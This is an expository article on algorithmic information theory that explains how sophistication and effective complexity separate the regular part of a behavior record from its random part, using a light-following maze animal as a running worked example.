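# Sophistication and Effective Complexity: Measuring the Meaningful Part of Behavior

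## What does it mean to split behavior into a regular part and a random part?

Sophistication and effective complexity measure how much pattern an object contains. Both belong to algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The computer scientist Moshe Koppel proposed sophistication in the 1980s, and the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in the 1990s. Both measures split a short description of an object into a part that describes its regularities and a part that specifies its random details, and count only the length of the first part.

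The object being split can be a photograph, a genome or a record of behavior. Suppose an animal chooses between the left and right arms of a maze 10,000 times. On each trial a lamp lights one arm, and the animal goes to the lit arm in all but 500 trials, with no pattern to the exceptions. Its record combines a rule (go to the light) with random lapses. To find how many bits of the record belong to the rule, we need a way to count bits and a principled way to separate the rule from the lapses.

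### Program length

The count of bits comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, a loop whose counter takes about 14 bits. The digits of π look random, yet a program of fixed size can print as many of them as you want. By contrast, a string from 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that quotes the string in full.

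*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) proves by counting that few sequences of coin tosses can be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of length n, but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 20, that is less than one string in a million.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A compiler written in LISP that translates Java programs, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a LISP program for x. The two complexities therefore differ by at most roughly the length of a compiler, however long x is. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can be large compared with the complexity of a single short string, so Grünwald and Vitányi treat a bare statement like "K(a) = b" as close to meaningless.

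The literature uses two versions of the measure. Plain complexity, C(x), places no restriction on the form of programs. Prefix complexity, K(x), requires self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that two programs can stand back to back without a separator. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, a survey of the field, note that the versions differ by at most the order of log n bits for a string of length n. (All logarithms here are to base 2, so log 10,000 is about 13.)

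No program can compute K exactly for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Compression software gives upper bounds on K, but no general method can determine how far a bound is above the true value.

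Even an exact value of K would not answer the question about the animal, because K counts every bit in the shortest description, whether that bit describes a pattern or randomness. A sequence of coin tosses has no pattern, yet its K is about as high as that of any string of the same length. For this reason, *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015), a study of human and animal behavior, also uses logical depth, which is roughly the running time of an object's shortest programs.

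### Behavior strings and free inputs

A behavior string records an agent's choices in order as bits. Here it has 10,000 bits, with 0 for left and 1 for right. In *The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence*, Ryabko and Reznikova (2009) reviewed experiments in which a scout ant found food in a branching maze and then passed the route on to its nestmates by touch. They wrote each route as a word in the letters L and R. The word LLLLLLLL can be shortened to "8 L", but LRRLRL, though a shorter word, probably can't be shortened. Among seven routes of equal length, the scouts took less time to pass on the more regular ones.

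Unlike the ants' choices, the light-following animal's choices depend on something outside it, the lamp, so the description has to account for the lamp's positions. Conditional complexity is a way to do this. Let x be the list of choices and y the list of lit sides. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, without counting the length of y.

Suppose a coin toss picked the lit side on each trial. The list of choices alone then has no pattern. It matches the random list of lit sides in 9,500 places, and a random list with 500 entries flipped at places unrelated to the lamp is still random. So K(x) is about 10,000 bits, and the rule "go to the light" doesn't shorten the program, which would also have to contain all 10,000 lit sides. If the program is given the lit sides, y, as input, the rule produces 9,500 of the choices, and only the 500 exceptions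 have to be specified. Including the information in y would count the experimenter's coin tosses as part of the animal's behavior.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) follow the same convention in *Agents and Devices*, a paper on how to tell agents from mere mechanisms. They treat a system as something that receives inputs and returns outputs, and they compute the probability of the outputs given the inputs. Laboratory experiments often build in this convention. In *Contrasting Effects of Larval Escitalopram and Serotonin-Synthesis Inhibitor on Adult Phototaxis*, Krams, Kolbjonoks and colleagues (2025) tested fruit flies individually in a small maze for 40 trials each. They lit one arm at random in each trial and recorded only whether the fly went toward the light or away from it. Flies raised on ordinary food went toward the light in 73% of trials.

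Which behavior counts as random also depends on y, the information given in advance. If the animal's 500 lapses coincided with noises in the next room, and nobody recorded the noises, the lapses would look random. The lapses would become part of the rule if y included a log of the noises.

### Models and two-part codes

A two-part code describes a string by first specifying a model and then giving the bits that pick out the string among those the model allows. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate this with observations of the planets. The model contains the law of gravity and the settings of the observation, and the remaining bits encode the measurement errors.

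The simplest kind of model is a finite set S of strings that has x as a member. Its complexity, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints a list of all the members and halts. Once the list is available, x needs only its position in it, its index, which takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The whole description costs

K(S) + log |S| bits.

Since the two parts together amount to a program for x, this cost can never fall below K(x) by more than a constant.

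The program must finish its list, because otherwise every object would have a trivial explanation. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that if a program could keep producing members without ever indicating that the list was complete, the set of all strings with complexity at most k would have a very short description and would be a good model for every string of complexity k.

For the animal, let S be the set of all lists of 10,000 choices that depart from the lit sides in exactly 500 places. To specify S, given the lit sides, a program needs the instruction to follow the light and the number 500. Put the cost of this at 100 bits. The figure is only illustrative, since the true one depends on the programming language. The size of S, by contrast, is a matter of counting. It is the number of ways to place 500 exceptions among 10,000 trials:

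|S| = 10,000! / (500! × 9,500!).

When a fraction p of n places are exceptions, the logarithm of this number is approximately n × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, in bits, of one toss of a coin with bias p. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.05, H(p) is about 0.2864, which gives 2,864 bits. Stirling's formula for factorials adds a correction of −½ log(2πnp(1 − p)), about −6 bits. The result is 2,858 bits, or a little under 6 bits for each exception. The two-part description is therefore about 100 + 2,858 = 2,958 bits long, compared with 10,000 for the raw list.

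Orseau and colleagues' formula for an agent with a fixed goal and an unknown error rate gives the same number. For a record of T two-way choices, it counts log(T + 1) bits for the number of times the agent deviated from its goal, plus the logarithm of the number of ways to place those deviations in the record. For the animal, this comes to 13 + 2,858 bits. In the calculation above, the 13 bits that specify the number 500 are part of the rule's 100 bits.

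Whether a rule shortens the description depends heavily on the length of the record. Suppose a fly went toward the light in 29 of 40 trials, about the average for flies on ordinary food. Recording its 11 exceptions would take roughly 31 bits for their positions and 5 bits for their number, a total of 36 or 37 bits, compared with 40 for a raw list. Stating any rule would take more than the 3 or 4 bits saved, even if the preference is plain in pooled data from hundreds of flies.

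### Typicality, slack and sufficient statistics

A short total is one sign that a model suits a string. Another is that the string has nothing special about it within the model. A string x is typical in S when, even with S available, no description of x is much shorter than its index:

K(x | S) ≥ log |S| − β,

for some small constant β fixed in advance. Most members of any set are typical, by the same count that showed most strings to be incompressible. Only about one member in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than its index.

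Suppose the animal's 500 exceptions had fallen on every twentieth trial. The record would still belong to S, and the two-part code would still use 2,858 bits for the index, but a few extra instructions would be enough to compute the whole record from the lit sides. The record would be atypical in S, and S would leave out a regularity. In the original example the exceptions have no pattern, which is what it means for the record to be typical.

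Typicality is not enough, however, because a typical model can still contain irrelevant information. Vereshchagin and Shen give an example that applies directly to the animal. Suppose we remove one other record, picked at random, from S. The animal's own record is as typical in the reduced set as it was in S. Yet a program for the reduced set has to identify the missing record, which takes another 2,858 bits that have nothing to do with what the animal did. The extra bits show up in the two-part description length, which nearly doubles, while K(x | y) does not change.

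A good model therefore has to keep the two-part code about as short as the shortest description of any kind. The number of extra bits allowed is called the slack, and a model whose two-part code stays within it is a sufficient statistic. The term comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted a summary of a sample to keep all the relevant information in it. For tosses of a biased coin, the number of heads is such a summary, because the order of the tosses has no bearing on the bias. Papers set the slack differently. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2000) uses a constant wherever possible, since for highly regular data even a logarithmic error can obscure the quantity of interest. *Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) allows a constant multiple of log n.

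The set S passes the test for the animal. The animal's record is typical in S, so picking it out of S takes about 2,858 bits. S also adds no outside information, because anyone who has the record and the lit sides can recover S by counting the disagreements. So no description of the record, given the lit sides, is much shorter than 2,958 bits.

### The simplest sufficient model

Many other models also pass. The extreme case is the singleton {x}, the set whose only member is the record itself. A program for {x} is as long as a program for x, and the index takes log 1 = 0 bits, so the total matches the shortest description up to a constant. Gács and colleagues use this fact to guarantee that every string has at least one sufficient statistic. But the singleton model includes all 500 lapses, so its "regular part" is the whole of K.

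Many models lie between S and the singleton. For example, we can divide the list of S into 2^1,000 blocks of equal size and use the block that contains the record as the model. Describing this block takes 1,000 more bits than describing S, but the record's index within it takes 1,000 fewer. We can shift any number of bits up to 2,858 from the index to the model in this way. The table compares four models, taking the lit sides as given and leaving out small logarithmic terms.

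| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lists of 10,000 choices | a few | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Lists with exactly 500 exceptions to the light rule | 100 | 2,858 | 2,958 |
| One block of those lists | 1,100 | 1,858 | 2,958 |
| The record alone | 2,958 | 0 | 2,958 |

Total length rules out the set of all lists, which saves less than 100 bits on the model and pays 7,142 more on the index. It cannot choose among the other three. What separates them is the complexity of the model, and the theory picks the simplest model that is still sufficient, the minimal sufficient statistic. This choice is what removes the noise. Every bit of the index that moves into the model makes the model more complex and leaves the total as it was, so a preference for the simplest model sends the lapses back to the index. (A curve known as the structure function records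 the whole trade-off between model complexity and set size.)

The light-following animal thus has a regular part of about 100 bits and a random part of about 2,858 bits. An animal that picked sides by coin toss for 2,958 trials would have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but its regular part would be only a few bits, because the set of all lists of that length is already sufficient for its list.

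There may be no single right way to divide behavior into regular and random parts. Gács and colleagues note that the relevant information in a painting may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on one's interest. They use a mathematical condition, the minimal sufficient statistic, to determine the division without reference to anyone's interests. The resulting notion of relevance may differ from an observer's. For example, a biologist who studies lapses of attention would care most about the 2,858 bits that the theory sets aside as random.

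Finite sets are the easiest models to reason about, but a model can also be a probability distribution or a function. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a finite set can replace any probability distribution with finitely many outcomes. The replacement adds on the order of log n bits to the complexity of the model and at most a constant to the random part. For 10,000 choices, log n is about 13, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A change of that size would be small compared with a random part of 2,858 bits, but it could be a sizable fraction of a regular part of 100 bits.

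## How does Koppel's sophistication measure the regular part?

The simplest sufficient model of the light-following record was a finite set. Sophistication applies the same idea but uses computer programs as models. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that captures the object's regularities and takes the remaining information as input. Andrei Kolmogorov had used finite sets to describe the trade-off between model and noise in talks in 1973 and 1974. Moshe Koppel began publishing on sophistication in 1987, starting from a different question.

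### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov left almost nothing in writing about the structure function. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, pieced the idea together from abstracts, seminar notes and other people's accounts. A photograph from a 1973 conference in Tallinn shows Kolmogorov giving a talk with the definition on the board, and the abstract of an April 1974 talk to the Moscow Mathematical Society gives it in a few lines. The structure function of a string x maps each number k to the logarithm of the size of the smallest finite set that contains x and has complexity at most k. This logarithm is the length of x's index in the set.

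The function can be plotted as a curve, with k on the horizontal axis and the length of the index on the vertical axis. For a string x of n bits, the curve starts at a height of about n, because a model of only a few bits can be little more than the set of all n-bit strings. It reaches zero when k is about C(x), which is enough to describe the singleton {x}. Between these points, k and the height add up to at least C(x), because no two-part code is shorter than the shortest program for x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2013), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection*, call the line where the sum equals C(x) the sufficiency line. A set whose point lies on this line is a sufficient statistic.

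The curve must also fall by at least one bit for each bit added to k, apart from logarithmic terms, because we can always move bits from the index to the model by cutting a set into equal blocks. Banerjee calls this the halving law, because each extra bit of model complexity at least halves the set. The curve may fall much faster. Leonid Levin, whom Kolmogorov had asked how the curve could behave, proved in the early 1970s that it can take almost any shape within these limits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi later proved a sharper version.

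For the light-following record, with the lit sides given, the curve starts at a height of 10,000 and falls to about 9,900 as k approaches 100 bits. At 100 bits, k is large enough to describe the set of records with exactly 500 exceptions, and the curve drops to 2,858, reaching the sufficiency line. It then follows the line down to zero at k = 2,958. The size of the regular part is the value of k where the curve first touches the line, here 100 bits.

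Kolmogorov was interested in randomness. His 1974 abstract calls a string with no short description random only in a "negative" sense. To be random in a positive sense, the string must have a curve that reaches the sufficiency line at a fairly small k and then follows it down, because a simple set then accounts for everything except noise. The animal's record is random in the positive sense.

At a seminar in 1981, Kolmogorov proposed a seemingly different test of a model: whether x is typical in a simple set. The mathematicians there do not seem to have known about the earlier curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi later proved that the two tests agree up to logarithmic terms. For any limit on model complexity, the smallest set that contains x is also one in which x is about as typical as the limit allows. This is a good reason to judge models by the length of the two-part code. A practical reason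 is that a search can keep lowering its estimate of the shortest two-part code and approach the true value from above, whereas no such procedure exists for typicality.

### Koppel's question about planning

In the abstract of *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* (1987), Koppel writes that sophistication formalizes the amount of planning that went into the construction of a string. In an article published the next year, which Semenov and colleagues quote, Koppel expresses the same idea by asking what "minimal amount of intelligence" we must attribute to an unknown source that is broadcasting the string.

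Koppel divided the shortest description of a string into a program P, which represents the string's structure, and data D, which select the string from the class of strings with that structure. The length of P measures the planning needed to produce the string. Tossing a coin requires no planning, however complex the output, and repeating one symbol requires hardly any.

Sophistication measures the least planning that could have produced a string, which can be far less than the planning that actually went into it. If a novelist encrypts a finished book by combining each of its bits with a fresh coin toss, the encrypted text alone is a typical random string, so its sophistication is close to zero. Computing time doesn't add to sophistication either. A program of fixed size can produce a million digits of π when given the number of digits, however long the computation takes. Logical depth is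 the measure that accounts for computing time.

Koppel's original definition applies to infinite sequences. In the version given in Antunes's doctoral thesis, *Useful Information* (2002), one program has to work for every initial segment of the sequence, and the input for a longer segment has to extend the input for a shorter one. The combined length of program and input may exceed the segment's complexity by at most a constant, no matter how long the segment is. The 1987 abstract also credits the definition to Henri Atlan, who published a joint paper on the subject with Koppel in 1991.

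The infinite setting helps explain why Koppel calls the program the "projectible part" of the description. The rule "go to the light" would still apply on trial 10,001. The positions of the first 500 exceptions carry no information about that trial, because they have no pattern.

### The definition for finite strings

Records of behavior are finite, and for a single finite string the phrase "at most a constant" excludes nothing, since some constant is large enough to cover the whole string. A finite version has to state the number of extra bits. Antunes gave one in the thesis and then developed the theory with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. In the form that Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use, the sophistication of x with slack c, written soph_c(x), is the length of the shortest program p such that

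- p halts on every input,
- p prints x on some input d, and
- |p| + |d| ≤ C(x) + c.

Here |p| and |d| are the lengths of the program and the input in bits.

Because p must print x on some input, p is a model of x. Its outputs on other inputs of the same length are the strings that share x's structure. For the animal, p can contain the light rule and the number 500, and read d as a position in the list of possible placements of the exceptions. Every value of d then gives a record of an animal that follows the light with 500 exceptions.

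The limit on |p| + |d| plays the same role for programs that sufficiency plays for sets. For example, it excludes a program that copies its input to its output, because that program would need the animal's whole 10,000-bit record as input.

Choosing the shortest qualifying program keeps the noise out of the model, as choosing the simplest set did. A program with the whole string written into it can also meet the limit, and Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* uses one to show that sophistication is never much larger than complexity. The program is the shortest program for x with an instruction in front to ignore any input. It halts on every input and is only a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program, so at least one program qualifies once c is large enough to cover the instruction. If c is too small for any program to qualify, Antunes and colleagues set sophistication to infinity.

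### Why the program must always halt

A program is called total if it halts on every input, and so computes a total function. Sophistication would be useless as a measure if it did not require programs to be total.

An interpreter is a program of some constant length u that runs its input as another program. Given the shortest program for x as input, it prints x. The two parts together have u + C(x) bits, which is within the slack when c is at least u. If the definition allowed the interpreter as a model, every string would have a sophistication of at most u. The interpreter would be the regular part of both a genome and a list of coin tosses, and everything specific to the genome would be in the input.

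Totality rules out the interpreter, which never halts when its input is a program that runs forever. It also rules out any substitute that would work equally well for all strings. Suppose that, for some constant b, a total program f could print every string x from an input at most b bits longer than C(x). Then we could estimate C(x) for any x by running f on all inputs in order of length until one printed x. Every run would finish, so we would eventually find such an input, and its length would be within a constant of C(x). No program can estimate C that closely for all strings, for the same reason that none can compute it exactly.

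For finite sets, requiring the program to finish listing the members has the same effect. Both rules still allow an interpreter that stops after a preset number of steps, and this interpreter can replace the full one for strings whose shortest programs run quickly.

### Three values

The string of 10,000 ones has a sophistication of a few bits, because a very short total program can read a number and print that many ones. The program's input is the 14-bit number 10,000. Vitányi similarly treats a pattern that repeats 13 times by assigning the pattern to the model and counting the number of repetitions as random.

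For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the copying program is enough. It is total, takes a few bits, and has the string itself as its input. The program and input together take about 10,000 bits, which is also the complexity of the string, so the sophistication is again only a few bits. The two strings have complexities near the bottom and top of the possible range, but both have sophistication near zero.

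For the light-following record, the program with the light rule is about 100 bits long and its input is about 2,858 bits long, the same lengths as the set and the index. The sophistication is about 100 bits, provided that no much shorter rule captures a useful part of the preference for light.

This value depends on the slack c, as Kolmogorov's curve shows. The curve gives the shortest index for each model complexity, whereas Koppel fixed the number of extra bits and looked for the shortest model. The sophistication with slack c is the model complexity at which the curve first meets the sufficiency line raised by c bits. For model complexities below 100 bits, the animal's curve runs about 7,042 bits above the original line, so for any slack smaller than that, the sophistication is 100 bits. Once c passes about 7,042, the copying program qualifies and the sophistication falls to a few bits.

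A slack of 7,042 would allow a description more than three times as long as the shortest one, so the fall matters little in practice for this record. Other strings have curves that stay just above the line for a long way, and their sophistication can drop sharply when the slack grows by a few bits.

We could do the arithmetic because we know how each of the three strings arose. Vitányi proved that no program can compute sophistication for every string. His proof uses the fact that for every large n there are strings with sophistication above n − 2 log n. If sophistication were computable, a short program could find the first such string from n, so the string's complexity would be on the order of log n. But a string's complexity is at least its sophistication, up to a constant, and this string's sophistication is nearly n.

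### Sets, functions and distributions

Koppel's models are functions, Kolmogorov's are sets, and a statistician would probably prefer probability distributions. The light rule can take any of these forms. As a distribution, it assigns probability 0.95 to the lit side on each trial, independently of the other trials. The random part of a record x is then log 1/P(x), the number of bits an efficient code based on the distribution P uses for x. For a record with 500 exceptions in 10,000 trials, this is 2,864 bits.

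| Form of the light rule | Bits for the model | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of records with exactly 500 exceptions | 100 | 2,858 | 2,958 |
| Function that reads the number of exceptions from its input | about 87 | about 2,871 | 2,958 |
| Distribution with a 5% rate of exceptions | about 100 | 2,864 | about 2,964 |

The function in the table is slightly simpler than the set because it doesn't contain the number 500. That number takes about 13 bits, and the function gets it from the input, where it counts as noise. The distribution is a little less efficient than the set because it also assigns some probability to records with other numbers of exceptions, such as 499 or 510.

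Vereshchagin and Vitányi give general ways to convert one form into another. A set becomes a distribution if we give all its members equal probability, and it becomes a function if we number its members and have the function output the member with a given number. Either step adds only a constant number of bits. To turn a function into a set, we run it on every input of the same length as d and collect the outputs. This ends because the function is total, but the program for the set must also contain the length of d, which takes on the order of log n bits.

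Collecting all strings that are about as probable as x or more probable turns a distribution into a set. For the animal, this set contains all records with at most 500 exceptions. It is about 6% larger than the set in the table, which adds less than a tenth of a bit to the index.

These conversions make the three versions of sophistication agree up to logarithmic terms. Antunes and colleagues allow a logarithmic shift in the slack as well as in the value. The shift in slack matters near a sudden drop. If the function version of the animal's sophistication fell at a slack of 7,042 and the set version at 7,055, then at 7,050 the function version would be a few bits and the set version still about 100. In *m-sophistication*, Bauwens requires the inputs to functions to be self-delimiting, which makes the function and distribution versions agree even more closely, to within a constant in both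 slack and value.

The agreement also answers an objection that Vitányi raises. Each step from sets to distributions to total functions to all programs gives a more general class of models, which might be expected to contain simpler ones. If the regular part kept shrinking with each step, its size would reflect the choice of class more than anything in the string. Vitányi shows that this does not happen. The size of the regular part differs only logarithmically between sets and total functions, then collapses in a single step when the class includes a program that can imitate all the others.

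## How does Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity differ?

Gell-Mann and Lloyd approached the problem from physics, where a theory of an object is often a probability distribution over the objects that could have occurred in its place. Effective complexity is the complexity of the best such distribution. In its basic form, it agrees closely with sophistication. The main difference is that Gell-Mann and Lloyd also let an observer decide which features of the object a theory has to explain.

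Gell-Mann and Lloyd set out the measure in a 1996 article and returned to it in a 2004 book chapter, *Effective Complexity*. There they define it, in nontechnical language, as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. They think it would take a great many quantities to capture everything people mean by complexity, and that this one comes closest to what the word means in conversation and in most scientific writing.

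Gell-Mann and Lloyd describe an object's regularities by placing it in an ensemble, a set of possible objects, each with a probability. For the light-following animal, the ensemble can be the distribution form of the light rule, with a lapse rate of 5%. Nearly all the probability goes to lists that share the preference for light. The positions of the lapses differ between lists, so they are not part of the regularities.

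### Total information

Any ensemble E has two costs. Its complexity, K(E), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Its entropy, H(E), is the average of log 1/E(x) over the ensemble, where E(x) is the probability of the string x. The entropy is roughly the number of bits needed, on average, to pick out one member once the ensemble is known. Hartle and Gell-Mann (2021), in *A Measure of Classicality*, a paper whose core text dates from the 1990s, credit R. Schack with a proof that a slight change to the reference computer brings this average within one bit of the entropy. The sum of the two costs is the total information:

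Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E).

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned Gell-Mann and Lloyd's proposal into a precise definition. They explain the sum K(E) + H(E) by imagining a scientist who has one observation and wants to guess the process behind it. A good guess should be simple, so K(E) should be small, and it should favor some outcomes over others, so H(E) should be small too. Either is easy to achieve alone. The uniform distribution over all lists of 10,000 choices is very simple but has the highest possible entropy. An ensemble that contains only the animal's actual record has zero entropy but is as complex as the record.

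Total information depends only on the ensemble, so a low total is meaningful only if the ensemble also fits the object. For example, the ensemble in which the animal follows the light on every trial has zero entropy and a complexity below 100 bits, so its total is very low. But it assigns zero probability to the animal's actual record, which contains 500 lapses.

### The formal definition

Ay and colleagues measure the fit by probability. A string x is δ-typical for E when

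E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ)).

The comparison with 2^(−H(E)) comes from information theory. If we toss a biased coin many times, the sequence we get will almost certainly have a probability close to this value, meaning the exponent is off by only a small percentage. The parameter δ sets this percentage.

The 5% ensemble has an entropy of 2,864 bits, and a record with exactly 500 lapses has a probability of 2^(−2,864), so it is typical even with δ = 0. Each additional lapse makes a record 19 times less probable, which adds about 4.2 bits to its negative log probability. With δ = 0, the records with more than 500 lapses, about half of those the ensemble produces, would not count as typical. A δ of 0.033 admits records with up to 522 lapses, one standard deviation above the mean.

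This test is weaker than the typicality test for finite sets. Suppose again that the animal's lapses fall on every twentieth trial. The record still has 500 lapses, so its probability under the 5% ensemble is the same as before, and it passes. But a program of little more than 100 bits can print the record, while the ensemble's total information is 2,964 bits, so a limit on total information would rule out this ensemble.

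The effective complexity of x, with parameters δ and Δ, is the smallest K(E) among the computable ensembles for which

- x is δ-typical for E, and
- Σ(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

If no ensemble meets both conditions, the value is infinite. Δ is the slack, as c was for sophistication. An ensemble's entropy can be uncomputable even when a program can compute every probability in it, so Ay and colleagues allow only ensembles with a finite, computable entropy. K(E) includes the bits needed to compute that entropy.

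If x is δ-typical for E, an efficient code based on E describes x in at most H(E)(1 + δ) + 1 bits. Adding the program for E gives a complete description of x, which can't be shorter than K(x), so the total Σ(E) is at least K(x)/(1 + δ), up to a constant. With δ = 0 the total can't fall below K(x) by more than that constant, but with δ = 0.01 it could fall about 29 bits below the animal's 2,958.

Nobody can carry out this search in general, because it ranges over all computable distributions and depends on K(x). *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2020) lists effective complexity among several classic measures that their inventors meant as thought experiments, not as tools for real systems.

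### The entropy-complexity plane

Ay and colleagues, following Gell-Mann and Lloyd's 1996 article, illustrate the definition with a plot in which each ensemble is a dot, with its entropy on the horizontal axis and its complexity on the vertical axis. The lower part of the plot has few dots, because at most 2^k ensembles have a complexity of k bits. Ensembles with the same total information lie on a line that slopes down to the right at 45 degrees, because total information is the sum of entropy and complexity.

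The dots for which x is typical all lie on or above the line where the total equals K(x), apart from the small allowance for δ. The ensemble that contains only x sits at the top left end of this line, at zero entropy and a height of K(x). A second line, Δ bits above the first, marks the largest total allowed. Of the dots for which x is typical, those between the two lines are the good theories, and the height of the lowest one is the effective complexity.

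For the animal, the uniform distribution over records with exactly 500 lapses is on the first line, at a height of 100. The ensemble with the 5% lapse rate has about the same height but is 6 bits to the right, so it counts as a good theory only if Δ is at least about 6. The uniform distribution over all lists is far outside the band.

This is Kolmogorov's curve with the axes swapped, and the two give nearly the same answer. Ay and colleagues prove that effective complexity without added conditions matches the size of the minimal sufficient statistic, up to terms on the order of log n, if we adjust the slack. The adjustment includes δ times K(x), so for the animal a δ of 0.01 adds roughly 30 bits of slack.

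### Random strings

Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted a measure that gives coin tosses a low score, and Ay and colleagues prove that theirs does. They call a string x of length n r-incompressible when

K(x) ≥ n + K(n) − r.

The K(n) term appears because a self-delimiting program must encode the string's length as well as its bits. The share of strings that fail is at most 2^(−r), up to a constant factor, so most strings pass for even a modest r.

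By the theorem, any r-incompressible string x of length n has effective complexity at most log n + O(log log n), whatever the value of δ, if the slack is at least r plus a constant. The proof uses a single ensemble, the uniform distribution over all strings of length n. Its entropy is n, and every string in it has probability 2^(−n), so x is typical even with δ = 0. A program needs only n to compute the distribution, so the distribution's complexity is K(n) plus a constant. The sum of entropy and complexity is then n + K(n) plus a constant, which exceeds K(x) by at most r plus a constant. The ensemble is therefore inside the band for x, so the effective complexity of x can't be much above K(n). The argument fails for a string that is far from incompressible, because n + K(n) then exceeds K(x) by more than the slack allows.

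For 10,000 coin tosses, log n is about 13 bits, and the log log n term covers the extra bits that mark where the number ends. Koppel's copying program needs only a few bits for the same string because it gets the length from its input. This difference disappears for behavior strings. The list of lit sides is as long as the list of choices, so a program can get n from the lit sides, which don't count toward its length.

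At the other extreme, a string of 10,000 ones has low effective complexity because the measure can never exceed K(x) + Δ. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have effective complexity close to their full length, but coin tosses almost never produce one.

### Long records from steady processes

Gell-Mann and Lloyd made a stronger claim than the theorem on coin tosses. They wrote that if no other conditions applied, "every entity would come out simple!" Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2011) quote this remark in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* and point out that, taken literally, it conflicts with the existence of strings with high effective complexity. They then prove a version of it for typical cases.

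Their result is about stationary processes, which are random processes whose statistics don't change over time. An example is an animal that lapses at a constant 5% rate, with each lapse recorded as a 1 and every other trial as a 0. Such a process has an entropy rate h, the average number of bits of new randomness per symbol, which is about 0.2864 for the animal. Let the slack be Δ = εn for some small fixed ε, so that it grows in proportion to the length of the record. Then for almost every sequence the process can produce, the effective complexity of the first n symbols is at most log n + O(log log n) once n is large enough. This holds even if the process isn't computable.

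The proof uses the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the kind of compression used in ZIP files, which shortens a text by replacing repeated phrases with references to their earlier occurrences. Pick a rational number r slightly above h, and take the set of all n-bit strings that the algorithm compresses to fewer than rn bits.

1. The set has at most 2^(rn) members, so the uniform distribution over it has an entropy of at most rn.
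2. A program can list the set if it has n, r and a copy of the algorithm. Its complexity is therefore about log n.
3. For long records, the algorithm compresses almost every output of the process to nearly h bits per symbol, so the record belongs to the set.
4. A theorem of A. A. Brudno shows that the record's own complexity is also close to hn.

The total information and K(x) are then both near hn, and for large n the gap between them fits within εn.

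The ensemble in this proof contains almost nothing about the process. Two processes with the same entropy rate can share it, even if one is a biased coin and the other follows an elaborate rule. The elaborate rule helps to compress the record, but it is counted in the bits that select the record from the ensemble, not in the ensemble's description. Much of this is because the slack grows with the record. With ε = 0.01, a record of 10,000 trials gets 100 bits of slack, as many as the whole light rule takes, and a record of a million trials gets 10,000 bits. However small ε is, the slack eventually exceeds the length of any fixed rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a simple ensemble will do when the slack is constant.

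Ay and colleagues also define a coarse version of the measure, which adds the excess total information to the score as a penalty instead of limiting it. For almost every output of a stationary process, this score also eventually stays below any fixed fraction of the record's length. They conclude that the measure would need further changes to reflect the complexity of the process itself, and they name Gell-Mann and Lloyd's conditions as one possibility.

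### Conditions chosen by an observer

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's remedy is to restrict which ensembles count. Ay and colleagues describe two reasons for doing this.

An investigator may judge a feature too important to leave to chance. Gell-Mann and Lloyd give the example of a physicist who wants theories of the present state of the universe to account for the fine-structure constant, the number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. This physicist accepts only ensembles in which the expected value of the constant is close to 1/137. A colleague who regards the number as an accident can use a simpler ensemble that allows many values. The first physicist tends to arrive at a higher effective complexity for the same universe.

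The other reason is that the investigator may know things about x that the string doesn't contain. Suppose x records the microscopic state of a gas in a container. Someone who measured that state usually also knows the temperature or the total energy, at least roughly, and can rule out any ensemble that conflicts with those measurements as the process that produced x.

We choose a set C of permitted ensembles and look for the simplest one in C that meets the two earlier conditions. Ay and colleagues call the result the effective complexity of x constrained to C. A typical constraint requires the expected value of some measurable feature of strings under the ensemble to be close to its value for x. The constraint can also be the length of x, in which case C is the set of distributions over strings of exactly that length.

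Adding a constraint can't lower the effective complexity, because effective complexity is a minimum over the permitted ensembles and a constraint can only shrink that set. If the constraint removes every good theory, the value becomes infinite.

Suppose the first 1,000 trials in the animal's record happen to contain 58 lapses, where a steady 5% rate predicts 50. The difference is well within chance, but a biologist who studies learning considers it a real feature and accepts only ensembles in which the expected number is about 58, which rules out the 5% ensemble. A lapse rate of 5.8% throughout would meet the condition, but it would raise the entropy by about 330 bits, far outside any modest slack. An ensemble with one rate for the first 1,000 trials and another for the rest would also meet it. This ensemble needs perhaps 20 more bits to state than the 5% ensemble and lowers the entropy by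 only about 1 bit. If the slack is large enough to cover the difference, the regular part of the same string grows from about 100 bits to about 120.

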